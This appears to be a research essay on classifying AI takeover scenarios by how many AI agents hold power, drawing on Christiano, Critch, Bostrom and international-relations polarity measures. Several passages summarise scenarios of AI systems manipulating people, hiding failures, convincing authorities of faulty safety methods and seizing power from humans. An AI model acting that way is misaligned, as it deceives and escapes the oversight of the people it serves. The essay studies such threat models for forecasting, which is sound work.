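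Christiano's original essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), is more cautious than Clarke and Martin's summary, saying that there may be no discrete point at which "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". But people can pass a point of no return without recognising it. In Christiano's story, people manage for a while to repair the measures that AIs are exploiting. Eventually, millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals work against any large-scale repair, and people lose all real ability to influence where society is going. Clarke and Martin say that the point of no return comes sooner in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" than in part 1, which implies that part 1 has one, even if it is blurred.

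Other descriptions of gradual loss also include a decisive moment. Chin defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise describes threats and vulnerabilities that accumulate up to a trigger point. Kasirzadeh argues that risks usually considered ethical or social could add up until they pass critical thresholds. An analyst could count the AIs at the decisive moment in any of these accounts. But the count might explain very little, because the last disruption could come from a minor system, or from no AI at all, after other systems had done most of the damage.

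A deeper problem is that control may not pass from one party to another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, one group can lose control while another keeps it, and a group can lose control over minor matters while keeping it over important ones. Enough disruption can also cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it, in which case the question "who takes control?" has no answer.

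Christiano's story contains several such losses. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. Citizens feel safer because law enforcement hides its failures. Legislators pass laws that only appear to solve problems. Each group could lose control in a different year and to different systems.

Critch raises a related doubt about asking "who". He tells the slow "Production Web" story three times, changing which jobs AIs automate first and whether banks keep up. Humans die out in every version because competition keeps rewarding companies that produce more with less human involvement. He considers it equally valid to blame the many agents or the competitive pressure, but the remedies differ. People could give every AI a strong preference against harming humans, or reduce the pressure to compete. Counting the AIs at the decisive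 moment helps more with the first remedy than the second.

### Counting over a period

An analyst could label a scenario by what happens over a period instead of at a decisive moment. Kokotajlo calls a takeoff multipolar if progress in AI capabilities is widely distributed during the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major point of no return that AI might cause. He expects even that point to be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence.

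This works well for "What failure looks like, part 1". Many AIs have influence throughout, so the scenario counts as multipolar for any reasonable choice of period. Clarke and Martin probably reasoned similarly, because they classify it as multipolar despite finding no discrete point of irreversibility.

Treating the decisive moment as a period works badly when the number of agents changes during that period. "Soft takeoff" has many comparable AIs for most of its crucial period and one dominant AI at the end. An analyst who labels the scenario by the number of agents present for most of the period will write "multipolar", the same label they would give it based on the starting number.

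Averaging the number of agents over time doesn't solve this, because very different scenarios can have nearly the same average. In the invented case from the first section, five AIs are active in March, and mergers and one elimination leave two by August. If each change happens at the beginning of its month, the average from March until humans lose control in October is about 3.4. A scenario with three or four AIs throughout would have nearly the same average.

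### The last chance to reverse course

A scenario can also be labelled by the number of agents at the first point when humans could no longer reverse what was happening. Christiano uses a similar idea in part 2. He expects the catastrophe to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, since that would be the first time humans were unable to recover. A few automated systems fail, the failures spread, and people are left with many influence-seeking AIs that they probably cannot remove. The scenario is clearly multipolar at that point.

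An analyst can use the same test to label part 1 without knowing the year when reversal became impossible, if there were many AIs both before and after that point.

One remaining difficulty is that "humans" could mean different groups, such as a single state or all states together. Christiano expects any state that slows down its use of AI to fall behind economically and militarily, so a single state might lose the ability to reverse course years before all states acting together would. An analyst has to decide whether reversal must be politically realistic or merely possible if everyone cooperated.

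The other difficulty is that humans may lose their last chance to intervene well before any AI wins. Kokotajlo suggests that the point of no return could come when a developer deploys a dangerous AI, when the AI finishes training, or even years earlier. An AI might only have to convince the authorities that a faulty safety method works.

He compares this with European colonial expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to change that. Those powers had been fighting each other the whole time. Humans could lose to AIs in the same way, before the contest between the AIs is decided.

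If that happened in "Soft takeoff", humans would lose their last chance while there were still many comparable AIs, so the label would be "multipolar". Clarke and Martin's "unipolar" refers to the later point when one AI can defeat everyone, including the other AIs. The decisive moments for humans and for the AIs can therefore need different labels, and a crux map would need a separate question for each.

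### Leaving the label blank

A compiler could also leave the polarity cell empty for any scenario without a decisive moment. This avoids inventing an event that the story doesn't contain, but someone searching the taxonomy for multi-agent risks would miss "What failure looks like, part 1", which involves many AIs from beginning to end. A reader also couldn't tell whether the compiler had found no decisive moment or didn't know how many AIs were involved. An entry such as "many throughout, no decisive moment" would avoid both problems.

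The label is harder to fill in when humans lose control gradually and the number of agents also changes. Suppose automated companies displace human decision-makers over thirty years while mergers reduce thousands of companies to one, and there is no year in which humans clearly lose control. Labelling by a period instead of a moment would give a range from thousands of agents to one, and the count at the last chance to reverse course would depend on a date that nobody could identify. None of Clarke and Martin's seven scenarios combines these features, so the objection is weaker against their taxonomy than it would be against one that included slow consolidation.

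## Labelling by the number of agents in the end state

Labelling by the end state can work for a scenario with no clear turning point, because the outcome may still be clear. For example, an analyst can label the thirty-year consolidation of automated companies "unipolar" without knowing when people lost control.

The best argument for this label is that a takeover might last months, while the arrangement it leaves behind might last thousands of years. In that case, nearly everyone who ever lives under powerful AI would live under the final arrangement. Scenarios that reach the same arrangement by different routes would have mostly the same consequences, and an intermediate stage would matter mainly for where it leads.

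### The long run in Bostrom's definition

Bostrom gives a long-run reason for having the concept of a singleton. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and he thinks a species able to solve them may develop very differently from one that can't. One of his examples is a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers wanted. Another is evolutionary pressure that slowly pushes a population towards a terrible future, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits succeed. Both processes could take a very long time, so their outcome depends on who is in charge throughout and hardly at all on the number of AI developers in the 2020s.

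The number of agents in the end state also affects whether a civilisation can recover from its mistakes. When there are many states, a badly run one may lose ground to its competitors, its people may leave, or it may copy a more successful neighbour. A badly run singleton can't be corrected in these ways because it has no neighbours.

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he considers this more likely than not. He points to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection could continue the trend, though wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder. The trend is fairly weak evidence for a final count of one, because every earlier step produced larger units that still had rivals.

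Beren (2026), in a blog post marked "wildly speculative", suggests that many separate AIs might gradually combine into one mind without any of them defeating the others. Beren argues that high communication and coordination costs prevent human organisations from growing into a single "supermind", whereas AIs have much lower costs. If AIs did combine in this way, the number of agents at the start or during a takeover would be a poor guide to the number in the long run.

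### Why intermediate arrangements might not last

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that the world must settle into one of three stable outcomes: a unipolar outcome, a multipolar outcome or an existential catastrophe. Before then, advanced AI could put one nation so far ahead that it can disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear weapons, with minimal retaliation. Power would shift quickly between nations, and AIs might be gaining power of their own. The essay argues that this period can't last long, because if several groups held a decisive strategic advantage in turn, one of them would probably use it to secure lasting control. It gives a probability of about 50% that the world settles into one of the three outcomes by the end of 2031.

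If this is right, a label for the start or for most of the transition describes a situation that will soon end. Some people expect the outcome to be settled even earlier. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Under that doctrine, the labels for the decisive moment and the end state would nearly always be the same.

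The argument about stability is most convincing when someone gains a decisive advantage, and less so when every lead stays too small to be decisive. The essay allows that a global moratorium could last for a while, as could a standoff in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It predicts that neither would delay superintelligence by more than a few decades, but gives little argument for that limit.

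In one of the essay's stories, a nuclear-armed state builds superintelligence first and gains a decisive advantage. Its government then gives up that advantage and uses the AI to grant all humans a roughly equal say in the future. The essay classifies this story as multipolar, which is accurate for the end state but not for the decisive moment, when a single government could have kept control for itself.

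The essay also estimates how likely each outcome is. The last column below follows from its figures.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if attempted | Chance of the attempt and no catastrophe | Chance of the attempt and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |

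The essay gives catastrophe a total probability of 7/12, or about 58%. According to a footnote, one superintelligence or several could rule after humanity loses power, but both cases count as "existential catastrophe". The polarity labels therefore apply only to the futures that avoid catastrophe. Someone building a taxonomy of AI threats needs the number of agents in the catastrophic futures, which the essay doesn't estimate.

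The essay also counts nations, whereas most AI threat taxonomies count AIs. In another of the essay's multipolar stories, the nuclear-armed states jointly build one superintelligence in a single complex of data centres, and it serves all their governments. A taxonomy that counts AIs would label that outcome unipolar.

### Counting rulers with Aristotle

Aristotle classified political regimes by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or for themselves. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) applies this scheme to three futures. Two are Bostrom's singleton and multipolar scenarios. The third is the "ecosystem", a network of AIs, people and companies that depend on one another, which comes from discussions among Japanese alignment researchers.

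| Future | Rulers | Rule for the common good | Rule for the rulers' benefit | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Philosopher king or monarchy | Tyranny | Whether alignment succeeds |
| Multipolar | Few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy | Whether competitors manage to cooperate |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity | Mob rule | Whether collective decision-making works |

Inoue accepts the view that nearly all conceivable situations converge on these three futures, citing Takahashi's work on branch points in the development of machine intelligence. If they do, a taxonomy of end states could be short. But each number of rulers appears with both a good and a bad form of government, so the number alone isn't enough to tell how the future turns out.

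Inoue does think the number of agents changes the odds, and considers a cooperative multipolar world "highly improbable" and the ecosystem the most promising of the three. But the reasons are mostly about how the agents relate to each other. Multipolar AIs compete, whereas members of an ecosystem would damage themselves by letting the network collapse, and a group of twelve AIs could be in either position. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* divides many-AI futures by how concentrated power is, from an oligopoly to a world where power is fully diluted. Concentration of power is closer to what a polarity label normally measures.

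Inoue's table is also static. It comes from Book III of Aristotle's *Politics*, and Aristotle explained in Book V how one regime turns into another. Inoue describes one such change, in which short-term opportunism or cascading failures turn a healthy ecosystem into mob rule. There are "many" rulers before and after, so an end-state count would not show the change.

### When the end comes

An end-state label has to refer to a date or period, but the usual definition of a multipolar scenario doesn't specify one. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, defines it as a scenario in which no single agent takes over the world. Nobody could ever confirm this, since an agent might take over the following year. A singleton is easier to confirm because people could observe one forming, though they would still have to judge whether it would last.

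Bostrom asks, in a chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios, whether a singleton could form after a transition to machine intelligence that left several powers in place. A 2020 summary of the book on the blog Productivity Readers describes two ways this could happen. A second technological transition might be large enough to give one of the superintelligent systems a decisive advantage. Or the powers might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and to share the resources of space.

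Many agents can also become few by integrating. Robin Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* discusses Carl Shulman's argument that whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds, would quickly lead to one or a few tightly integrated "superorganisms". That outcome could be unipolar or multipolar, but the argument suggests that a world with a huge number of separate minds could be a brief stage.

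*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), gives further reasons to doubt that a second breakthrough would produce a single ruler. It points out that turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945, and the bomb did not give the United States control of the world. Rival AIs could use such a delay to make similar discoveries. They would only need technology good enough to resist the leader, which Wu expects to take less time to develop than technology for dominating everyone. The leader might also hit a bottleneck while the others catch up.

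These arguments apply best to breakthroughs that take years to exploit. An AI that could turn a discovery into a weapon within days would leave its rivals much less time.

Wu claims only that competition between AIs would be stable for "a significant amount of time", not that it would last forever. The AIs would have different goals, and none would be able to destroy or control another. This claim is easier to defend than permanent multipolarity, but it may describe a long intermediate stage rather than an end state. Ten years would be a significant amount of time to a government, but very short on the timescale of Bostrom's hypothesis.

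*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies an outcome as multipolar if no nation has a decisive advantage and this continues until at least the end of the 21st century. A world of five equal powers would therefore count as multipolar even if they merged in 2105.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model stops after one round of attack and defence, so a "multipolar" result means only that the second AGI survived one attack. A forecaster who treats this as the end state has to assume that later attacks would also fail or that nobody would make them.

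A label for the end state also has to specify the region in which agents are counted. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government isn't a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach of Earth, but a universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. An analyst therefore has to decide whether "the world" means Earth or everywhere a rival could come from.

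### A forecast with a fixed date

Forecasting sites have to set a date so that forecasts can be scored. The Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), whose full wording adds "as opposed to a multipolar world", opened on 10 November 2023, closes on 1 January 2035 and resolves on 1 January 2050. In November 2025 the forecast was 33%, based on only 59 forecasters.

If the answer depends on how the world looks in January 2050, a world with several powers on that date would count as multipolar even if one of them took over in 2051. The phrase "result in" suggests a lasting consequence of the technology, but nobody can wait for all of its consequences before scoring a forecast.

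A simple calculation shows how much the date can matter. Suppose that transformative AI arrives at the start of 2030 and leaves several powers in place. Each year there is a 2% chance that one of them takes over permanently. The probability of a singleton after *n* years is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

That is 33% by 2050, 76% by 2100 and 97% by 2200. Someone with these beliefs could agree with both the 2025 Metaculus forecast and Bostrom's view that a singleton will probably form eventually. An analyst who took the 33% as a forecast of the end state would badly misread that person.

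The calculation assumes, like *Paths to singleton*, that a singleton never breaks up. If it instead had a 1% chance of breaking up each year, after which several powers again competed with the same 2% annual chance of a takeover, the world would have a singleton about two-thirds of the time in the long run, since 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. No arrangement would last, so there would be no end state, and any single label would describe the world only at a particular date.

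### Whether the final number matters

Even if everyone agreed on a date, the number of AIs in charge might matter less than whether humans have any power. Carlsmith defends this view by comparing humans with chimpanzees, which have very little power over what humans do even though no single person or institution rules the world. His risk estimate includes power lost to either one AI or many.

Carlsmith also separates the speed of AI progress from its concentration, since AI capabilities could advance very quickly while many actors stay close together in capability. So he doesn't think that knowing which kinds of progress produce a unipolar world would settle how dangerous AI is. Humans would be in a precarious position if nearly all of the most capable AIs were seeking power in unintended ways and driving most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition depends on how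 many AIs there are. Most of the ways AIs might gain power, such as through hacking, money and control of automated factories, matter in roughly the same way whether there is one AI or many.

Under this approach, the invented case from the first section has the same outcome whether two AIs share power in October or one rules alone in December. An analyst doesn't have to predict who wins the final contest or decide whether two closely cooperating AIs count as one. The analyst must still judge whether humans have lost power *permanently*, which requires predicting the long run.

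Carlsmith's argument is a good reason to give less weight to the number of agents in the end state, but it doesn't show that numbers are unimportant earlier. He says that the risk of some failure increases as more actors become able to build dangerous AI. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. Real developers' failures would probably be correlated, so the increase might be smaller. Misaligned AIs may also have to compete with each other, which could make it harder for any one of them to succeed.

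The chimpanzee comparison is also little help in distinguishing between bad futures. Chimpanzees are safer in some places than in others, partly because different groups of humans make different decisions. Under a single world government, one decision could protect all chimpanzees or none. Similarly, the number of AIs in charge might still affect how humans would live after losing power.

Critch and Tsimerman also leave out the number of agents, but they do so because they sort scenarios by intent. An analyst checks their categories in a fixed order (unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI) and uses the first that fits, so each "omnicide", an event that kills all or almost all humans, gets exactly one label.

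This labelling works even when the number of AIs is huge or unclear. In the story about states, countries automate their military "red lines" and hand control of tens of millions of drones to AI. One border violation triggers another until a global war kills almost everyone. The drones can keep fighting as the people they defend die out. An analyst can put the story under "states" without deciding whether each drone, fleet or country is an agent, or which of them survives.

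Readers also use the label to identify whose behaviour would have to change. A government could not tell from a final count of several drone fleets that the danger came from human leaders who made their automated defence policies too aggressive.

But intent can also change during a scenario. Suppose two states start a war, and an AI with its own desire to kill everyone takes control of the weapons and finishes it. The states' intent comes first in the order, so the scenario goes under "states", and someone searching for murderous AIs would miss it.

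Whether a case counts as intentional can also depend on small details. In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. They replace farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure, and most people starve. Machines also kill some violent protesters, but those killings don't cause the famine. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it results from an intent to kill even part of the population. If the protesters had been the last people able to stop the destruction of farmland, the story would arguably belong under "AI", even with the same number of robots and the same final death toll.

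Neither approach covers, for example, a future in which one nation uses its AI to rule everyone else permanently without killing most people or losing control of the AI. Carlsmith's argument covers only power lost to AI systems, and Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy covers only mass death. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies this future as unipolar and warns that it could become a stable authoritarian regime. In that case, the number of rulers is a large part of the problem, because nobody outside the regime has enough power to correct it.

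## Recording the whole sequence instead of one number

An analyst can also record the number of agents at each stage of a scenario instead of choosing one moment to count them. Readers can then work out the starting, decisive or final label from the record. The full sequence can't be recovered from a single label such as "unipolar", because the scenario could have begun with one AI or with thirty.

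Chin gives each risk one polarity value, and Clarke and Martin give each scenario one. Scholars of international relations have argued about polarity for much longer, and some record it at regular intervals over decades or centuries. Their results help show how useful the extra detail is.

### What one label hides

The invented case from the first section has five AIs, A, B, C, D and E. A and B merge into AB in May, and AB destroys C in June. D and E merge into DE in August, humans lose control in October, and AB defeats DE in December.

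The label "unipolar" gives no dates, so it can't show when a countermeasure would still work. It describes December, when people have no options left. In April, governments could have prevented the first merger by cutting the data links between AIs. By September, cutting links could have prevented only one more merger, and the main danger was a war between the two systems that remained. Shutting down data centres was possible until October.

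The label also hides whether the last agent got there by merger or by conquest, and therefore whose goals survive. Suppose the five AIs started with equal resources, AB took over C's, and D is the only one whose goals people could live with. If AB and DE had merged in December and weighted their goals by what each original system brought or captured, about a fifth of the world's resources would have gone to D's goals. After a conquest, none does. (If all five wanted things that were equally bad for people, the difference would hardly matter.)

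A label with only two values gives poor warning of consolidation. In the invented case, the label is "multipolar" in March and still "multipolar" in September, when only two systems are left. Someone who checked it every month would see no change until December, two months too late.

Forecasters who have different moments in mind can also seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance that several AIs take over and one later defeats the others, a 20% chance that several take over and all stay in power, and a 10% chance that there is only ever one. A journalist asks each how likely a "multipolar" catastrophe is. One thinks of the takeover and answers 90%, while the other thinks of the lasting outcome and answers 20%. Because their beliefs are identical, discussing the evidence about AI would not resolve the difference.

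The word "multipolar" is also ambiguous. According to the entry on polarity on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, it can mean either more than two centres of power or more than one. Two forecasters who both expect exactly two dominant AIs on the same day could therefore choose different labels.

### Triples

The simplest notation gives the number of agents at the start, at the decisive moment and at the end. The invented case is written many-many-one, and "Soft takeoff" is written many-one-?. Most of Clarke and Martin's other scenarios also need a question mark in the last place.

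A triple is most useful when the middle differs from both ends. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a government that gives up its decisive advantage. If the analyst counts nations, this scenario is many-one-many. Its starting and final labels are both "multipolar", so they omit the stage when one nation held the advantage.

But a triple can't show what happens between its three points, and "many" covers both two agents and two thousand. A triple also counts an AI with 90% of the world's computing power the same as an AI with 1%.

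### Effective numbers

The effective number gives less weight to weak agents. Political scientists use the same measure to count parties, so that a party with two seats doesn't count as much as one with two hundred. If each agent has a share *s* of the total power, the effective number is

1 / Σs².

Five agents with equal shares have an effective number of 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5. If one agent has a share of 0.6 and four have 0.1 each, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the effective number is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. For two agents with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2.

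If the winner of each fight takes the loser's share, the effective number in the invented case is 5 in March, 3.6 in May, 2.3 in June, 1.9 in August and 1 in December. A plain count would also have fallen each time. The effective number has a bigger advantage over the count when one AI buys more hardware until its share is 0.6. All five AIs still exist, so the count stays at 5, while the effective number falls to 2.5.

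Very different situations can have the same effective number. If one agent has a share of 0.6 and four rivals have 0.1 each, the effective number is 2.5, and the leader outweighs its rivals combined. Shares of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12 also give about 2.5, but in that case two strong agents are in a close contest. Reporting the largest share as well would distinguish these cases. The analyst must also decide what the shares measure. There is no threshold in the effective number at which a lead becomes decisive.

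### Groups of the original systems

The most detailed notation uses a partition to record which systems have joined. A partition divides a set into groups so that every member belongs to exactly one group. A merger joins two groups, and a split divides one. The table follows four equal systems through two stories that both end with one agent.

| Stage | Story of mergers | Effective number | Story of conquest | Effective number |
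|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A / B / C / D | 4 | A / B / C / D | 4 |
| 2 | AB / C / D | 2.7 | AB / C / D | 2.7 |
| 3 | AB / CD | 2 | AB / D (C destroyed) | 1.6 |
| 4 | ABCD | 1 | AB (C and D destroyed) | 1 |

If the decisive moment comes at stage 3, both stories are many-many-one. Their effective numbers differ at that stage but end at the same value. Only the groups show that all four systems contributed to the final agent in one story, while just two did in the other.

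Strictly speaking, the groups in the conquest story stop being a partition of the four systems at stage 3, because C no longer belongs to any of them. The analyst needs a separate list of destroyed systems and a new letter for each system that enters later.

Splits are harder to record. Writing that ABCD split into AC and BD implies that the original systems were still distinguishable inside it. But a true merger might have blended their goals so thoroughly that each half wants the same mixture. The labels ABCD-1 and ABCD-2 would then be more accurate, but the letters would show only ancestry and no longer indicate which systems have different goals.

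Something close to this notation already exists for states. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, defines a bloc as a set of major powers that all have defence pacts with one another, such as the United States, Britain and France in 1955. Each bloc counts as one pole, and so does each major power outside a bloc. Wayman then divides the number of poles by the number of major powers. AB / C / D has three poles among four major powers, so its ratio would be three-quarters. Alliances can overlap, which a partition doesn't allow. For example, A might have pacts with both B and C while B and C have none with each other.

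### Recording polarity year by year

The longest of these records is in Wilkinson's (2004) *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, which classifies the balance of power in the ancient Near East at ten-year intervals. An earlier version of the project had two values, a system of independent states or a universal empire. Wilkinson worried that these left out too much and switched to seven: no great powers, more than three, three, two, and three situations with one state on top. Those last three, which would all be recorded as "one" in a triple, are "unipolarity", where the strongest state can't get general obedience; "hegemony", where the others accept its leadership but run their own affairs; and "empire", where it governs nearly everyone directly.

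Wilkinson also names the powers at each date. Assyria is the only great power in every entry from 880 to 830 BC. After a revolt breaks out, the 820 BC list has six powers, none of them Assyria. The 810 BC list also has six, and Assyria is back among them. The count is the same in both years even though the membership has changed considerably. Someone who had picked 830 BC as the end state would have recorded a unipolar system, but that description no longer applied by 820 BC.

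Wilkinson judges each case from historical narratives. For modern states, scholars often use a formula that J. David Singer and colleagues published in 1972:

concentration = √[(ΣS² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)],

where N is the number of states and S is each state's share of their combined capabilities. The result is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one state has everything. For shares of 0.6 and four of 0.1, the squares add up to 0.40. Subtracting 1/5 leaves 0.20, dividing by 4/5 gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.5.

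The concentration formula starts from the same sum of squares as the effective number, but its adjustment for N can hide a merger. At stage 1 of the merger story, four equal systems have a concentration of 0. At stage 3, two equal groups also have a concentration of 0 if N is now 2, even though mergers have halved the number of agents. Mansfield (1992) avoids this problem in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* by separating concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality between them.

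*Measuring the concentration of military power in the international geopolitical system* (Bunyavejchewin, Thavornyutikarn and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to 145 states, averaging each state's share of total defence budgets and its share of total military personnel. Concentration fell from 0.282 in 2014 to 0.267 in 2023, equivalent to a rise in the effective number from about 12 to 13.

A label also requires a threshold. Wayman calls a system "power bipolar" if the two strongest states have more than 50% of all the major powers' capabilities, and otherwise "power multipolar". By this rule, the system was multipolar 34% of the time between 1815 and 1965. The rule has no unipolar category. If one state had 60% of capabilities and four others had 10% each, the system would count as bipolar because the top two would have 70% between them, though most writers on AI would probably call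 it unipolar.

The same calculations work for imagined futures. IFs, a forecasting model from the University of Denver, computes how concentrated power is among the great powers in future years, as an alternative to classifying a system as bipolar or multipolar by judgement. An AI scenario model could produce a similar series.

### Where the measures disagree

Scholars who agree that polarity means the number of great powers still disagree about how many exist now:

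- Røren (2024), in *Unipolarity is not over yet*, finds one, using a new measure of sophisticated military capabilities. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* reaches the same conclusion because only the United States can project military power worldwide.
- Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, finds two, the United States and China.
- *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* adds Russia.
- Bunyavejchewin and colleagues call the world multipolar since at least 2014.

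Part of the disagreement is about which states to include in the total. Bunyavejchewin and colleagues classify the international system as multipolar because the two strongest states have less than half of the military capabilities of all 145. But by their own figures, the United States and China had about 70% of the seven major powers' total in 2023, which is clearly bipolar by Wayman's rule. The effective number is about 13 for the 145 states and 3.5 for the seven. The same choice arises in an AI taxonomy, where even the strongest system may have a modest share if the total includes thousands of weak ones.

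Scholars also set different thresholds for a great power. Lind starts from a list of states that historians and political scientists already regard as great powers, and compares them with the leading state of their time. The middle half had between 17% and 45% of the leader's GDP, with a median of 27%. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades, though its GDP peaked at about 44% of the American level. Lind would therefore count a rival as a great power even if its economy were much smaller than the leader's. If GDP were the only measure of power, a leader and one rival at 27% would have an effective number of only 1.5.

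Scholars also disagree about what to measure. Røren treats wealth and population as signs of latent power, which a state could convert into military strength but hasn't yet. The Munich Security Conference reports that the unipolar school accuses its opponents of focusing too much "on potential rather than realized power". For AI, the equivalent question is whether to count a company that has enough chips to train a leading model but hasn't trained one.

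A poor choice of indicators can make the whole series misleading. Lind points out that one widely used index, which combines six measures of population, economic output and military strength, shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviets were falling behind in technology. The index measures size but not sophistication, and a count of AI systems that left out their abilities would have the same fault.

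Counting coalitions instead of states also gives a different result. During the Second World War, Europe had several major powers but only two hostile coalitions. For 1815 to 1965, Wayman finds almost no correlation (0.01) between how far power was concentrated in two states and how far alliances divided the major powers.

Even two measures of alliances can contradict each other. The 1950s were the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's measure, but among the four most multipolar by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's. Bueno de Mesquita includes minor powers and counts the possible pairs of alliance clusters, so a cluster consisting of Finland and Mongolia raised the total for 1960 from 45 to 55. Wayman doubts that such clusters had much effect on whether the major powers went to war.

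Year-by-year records still need a counting rule, but they make it easier to see which rule an author used. A reader can check the rule against years when the number of agents seems obvious.

### Whether the detail is worth the trouble

The obvious objection to recording the whole sequence is that there are too many possibilities to write a response plan for each. Two possible values at three moments give 2³ = 8 sequences, and adding a third value, such as "two", gives 3³ = 27. Ten systems can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways on a single date, or 678,570 if the analyst also records which systems have been destroyed.

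Some of this complexity is harmless. A taxonomy of twelve scenarios uses at most twelve sequences, however many are possible. Wilkinson's seven values at 81 dates allow about 10⁶⁸ sequences, but only one occurred, and it had little variety. Multipolar and unipolar periods dominated, and the extreme forms never appeared. The objection is more serious for a forecaster who must assign probabilities to the possible sequences.

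Keeping only the distinctions that would change a decision makes the list shorter. This works well for a government choosing defences. It cannot reverse the outcome after the decisive moment, so it can ignore the last place in each triple unless it cares which AIs win. Ignoring it reduces the eight sequences to four. Partitions can be grouped even more coarsely. If the only question is whether one trusted system out of ten is still independent, the 115,975 partitions fall into two groups: 21,147 in which it stands alone and 94,828 in which it has merged with at least one other.

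A reader deciding which catastrophe to prevent first might instead care most about the last entry in the triple, because a permanent war between AIs could be worse for any surviving humans than rule by one AI. A published taxonomy has both kinds of reader, so it should record somewhat more detail than either needs. Readers can easily combine categories, but they can't recover a distinction that the compiler left out.

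A more serious weakness is that analysts often don't know in advance which distinctions matter. Mansfield reports that earlier research had reached no consensus on how concentration relates to the outbreak of war, but his own results suggest an inverted U, with wars most frequent at intermediate levels. If an analyst split history into "concentrated" and "dispersed" periods at the middle of that range, each category would contain part of the peak and one of the peaceful extremes, so both might have about the same number of wars. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that concentration makes no difference and drop the variable.

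Wayman's results suggest that combining distinctions can cause a similar error. Three-quarters of the wars under power multipolarity were large, and three-quarters of those under power bipolarity were small. But in the twentieth century, war tended to increase after a shift towards two opposing alliances. A single "bipolar" label would therefore combine a feature associated with smaller wars with one associated with more war. These results are correlations from a small number of major wars, and the alliance result doesn't hold for the nineteenth century, so they are better evidence for keeping the two features separate than for any particular policy.

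More detail can also make a notation vaguer. William Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks criticize ordinary polarity labels as all-or-nothing and bad at capturing change. They describe the present world as "1 + Y + X", with one superpower, a rising one and an unspecified number of other great powers. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* accepts the criticism but finds the replacement inconsistent and unclear. An extra symbol is useful only if someone has defined what would move a country, or an AI, from one group to another.

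AI scenarios usually lack the detail needed to record the whole sequence. Critch's "Flash economy" mentions dozens of automated organisations without saying which of them merge or disappear before three come to dominate, so writing out a full partition would mean inventing most of it. Wilkinson had a comparable problem with kingdoms that vanish from the records. Wilkinson's rule was that a brief silence, or a long one in a kingdom whose list of kings is known, usually means that a state was busy with its own affairs, while a long unexplained silence means that its power had collapsed. A compiler of AI scenarios could simply write "unknown" wherever the story doesn't give a number.

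## What counts as one agent, and whether the number affects safety

Even a complete record of a scenario depends on a rule for what counts as one agent, which could be a company or a program. Counting agents is worthwhile only if their number affects how a scenario turns out, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### One pact under five counting rules

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model and run 1,000 copies of it. Each company organises its copies into 20 teams of 50, and one copy in each team coordinates the rest. In June the companies sign an unbreakable pact that commits all their systems to act jointly.

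| What counts as one agent | Before the pact | After the pact |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 2 | 2 |
| A running copy | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A team under a coordinator | 40 | 40 |
| A company's project | 2 | 2 |
| A coalition bound by agreement | 2 | 1 |

The scenario changes from multipolar to unipolar only if coalitions count as agents. Under the other four rules, no agents have merged. If both companies had licensed the same model, the first row would read 1 and 1, and the scenario would be unipolar even if the companies were at war.

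An analyst can also record a merger that never happened by changing the counting rule partway through. Suppose Alder and Birch had signed their pact years earlier. An analyst who writes "the two projects" in the May entry and "the alliance" in the July entry would record a fall from two agents to one, although nothing happened in between. This mistake is easy to make in a story that starts with companies and ends with blocs. An analyst can avoid it by keeping the project as the unit throughout and recording the pact as a link between projects, as partition notation does.

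### What each rule leaves out

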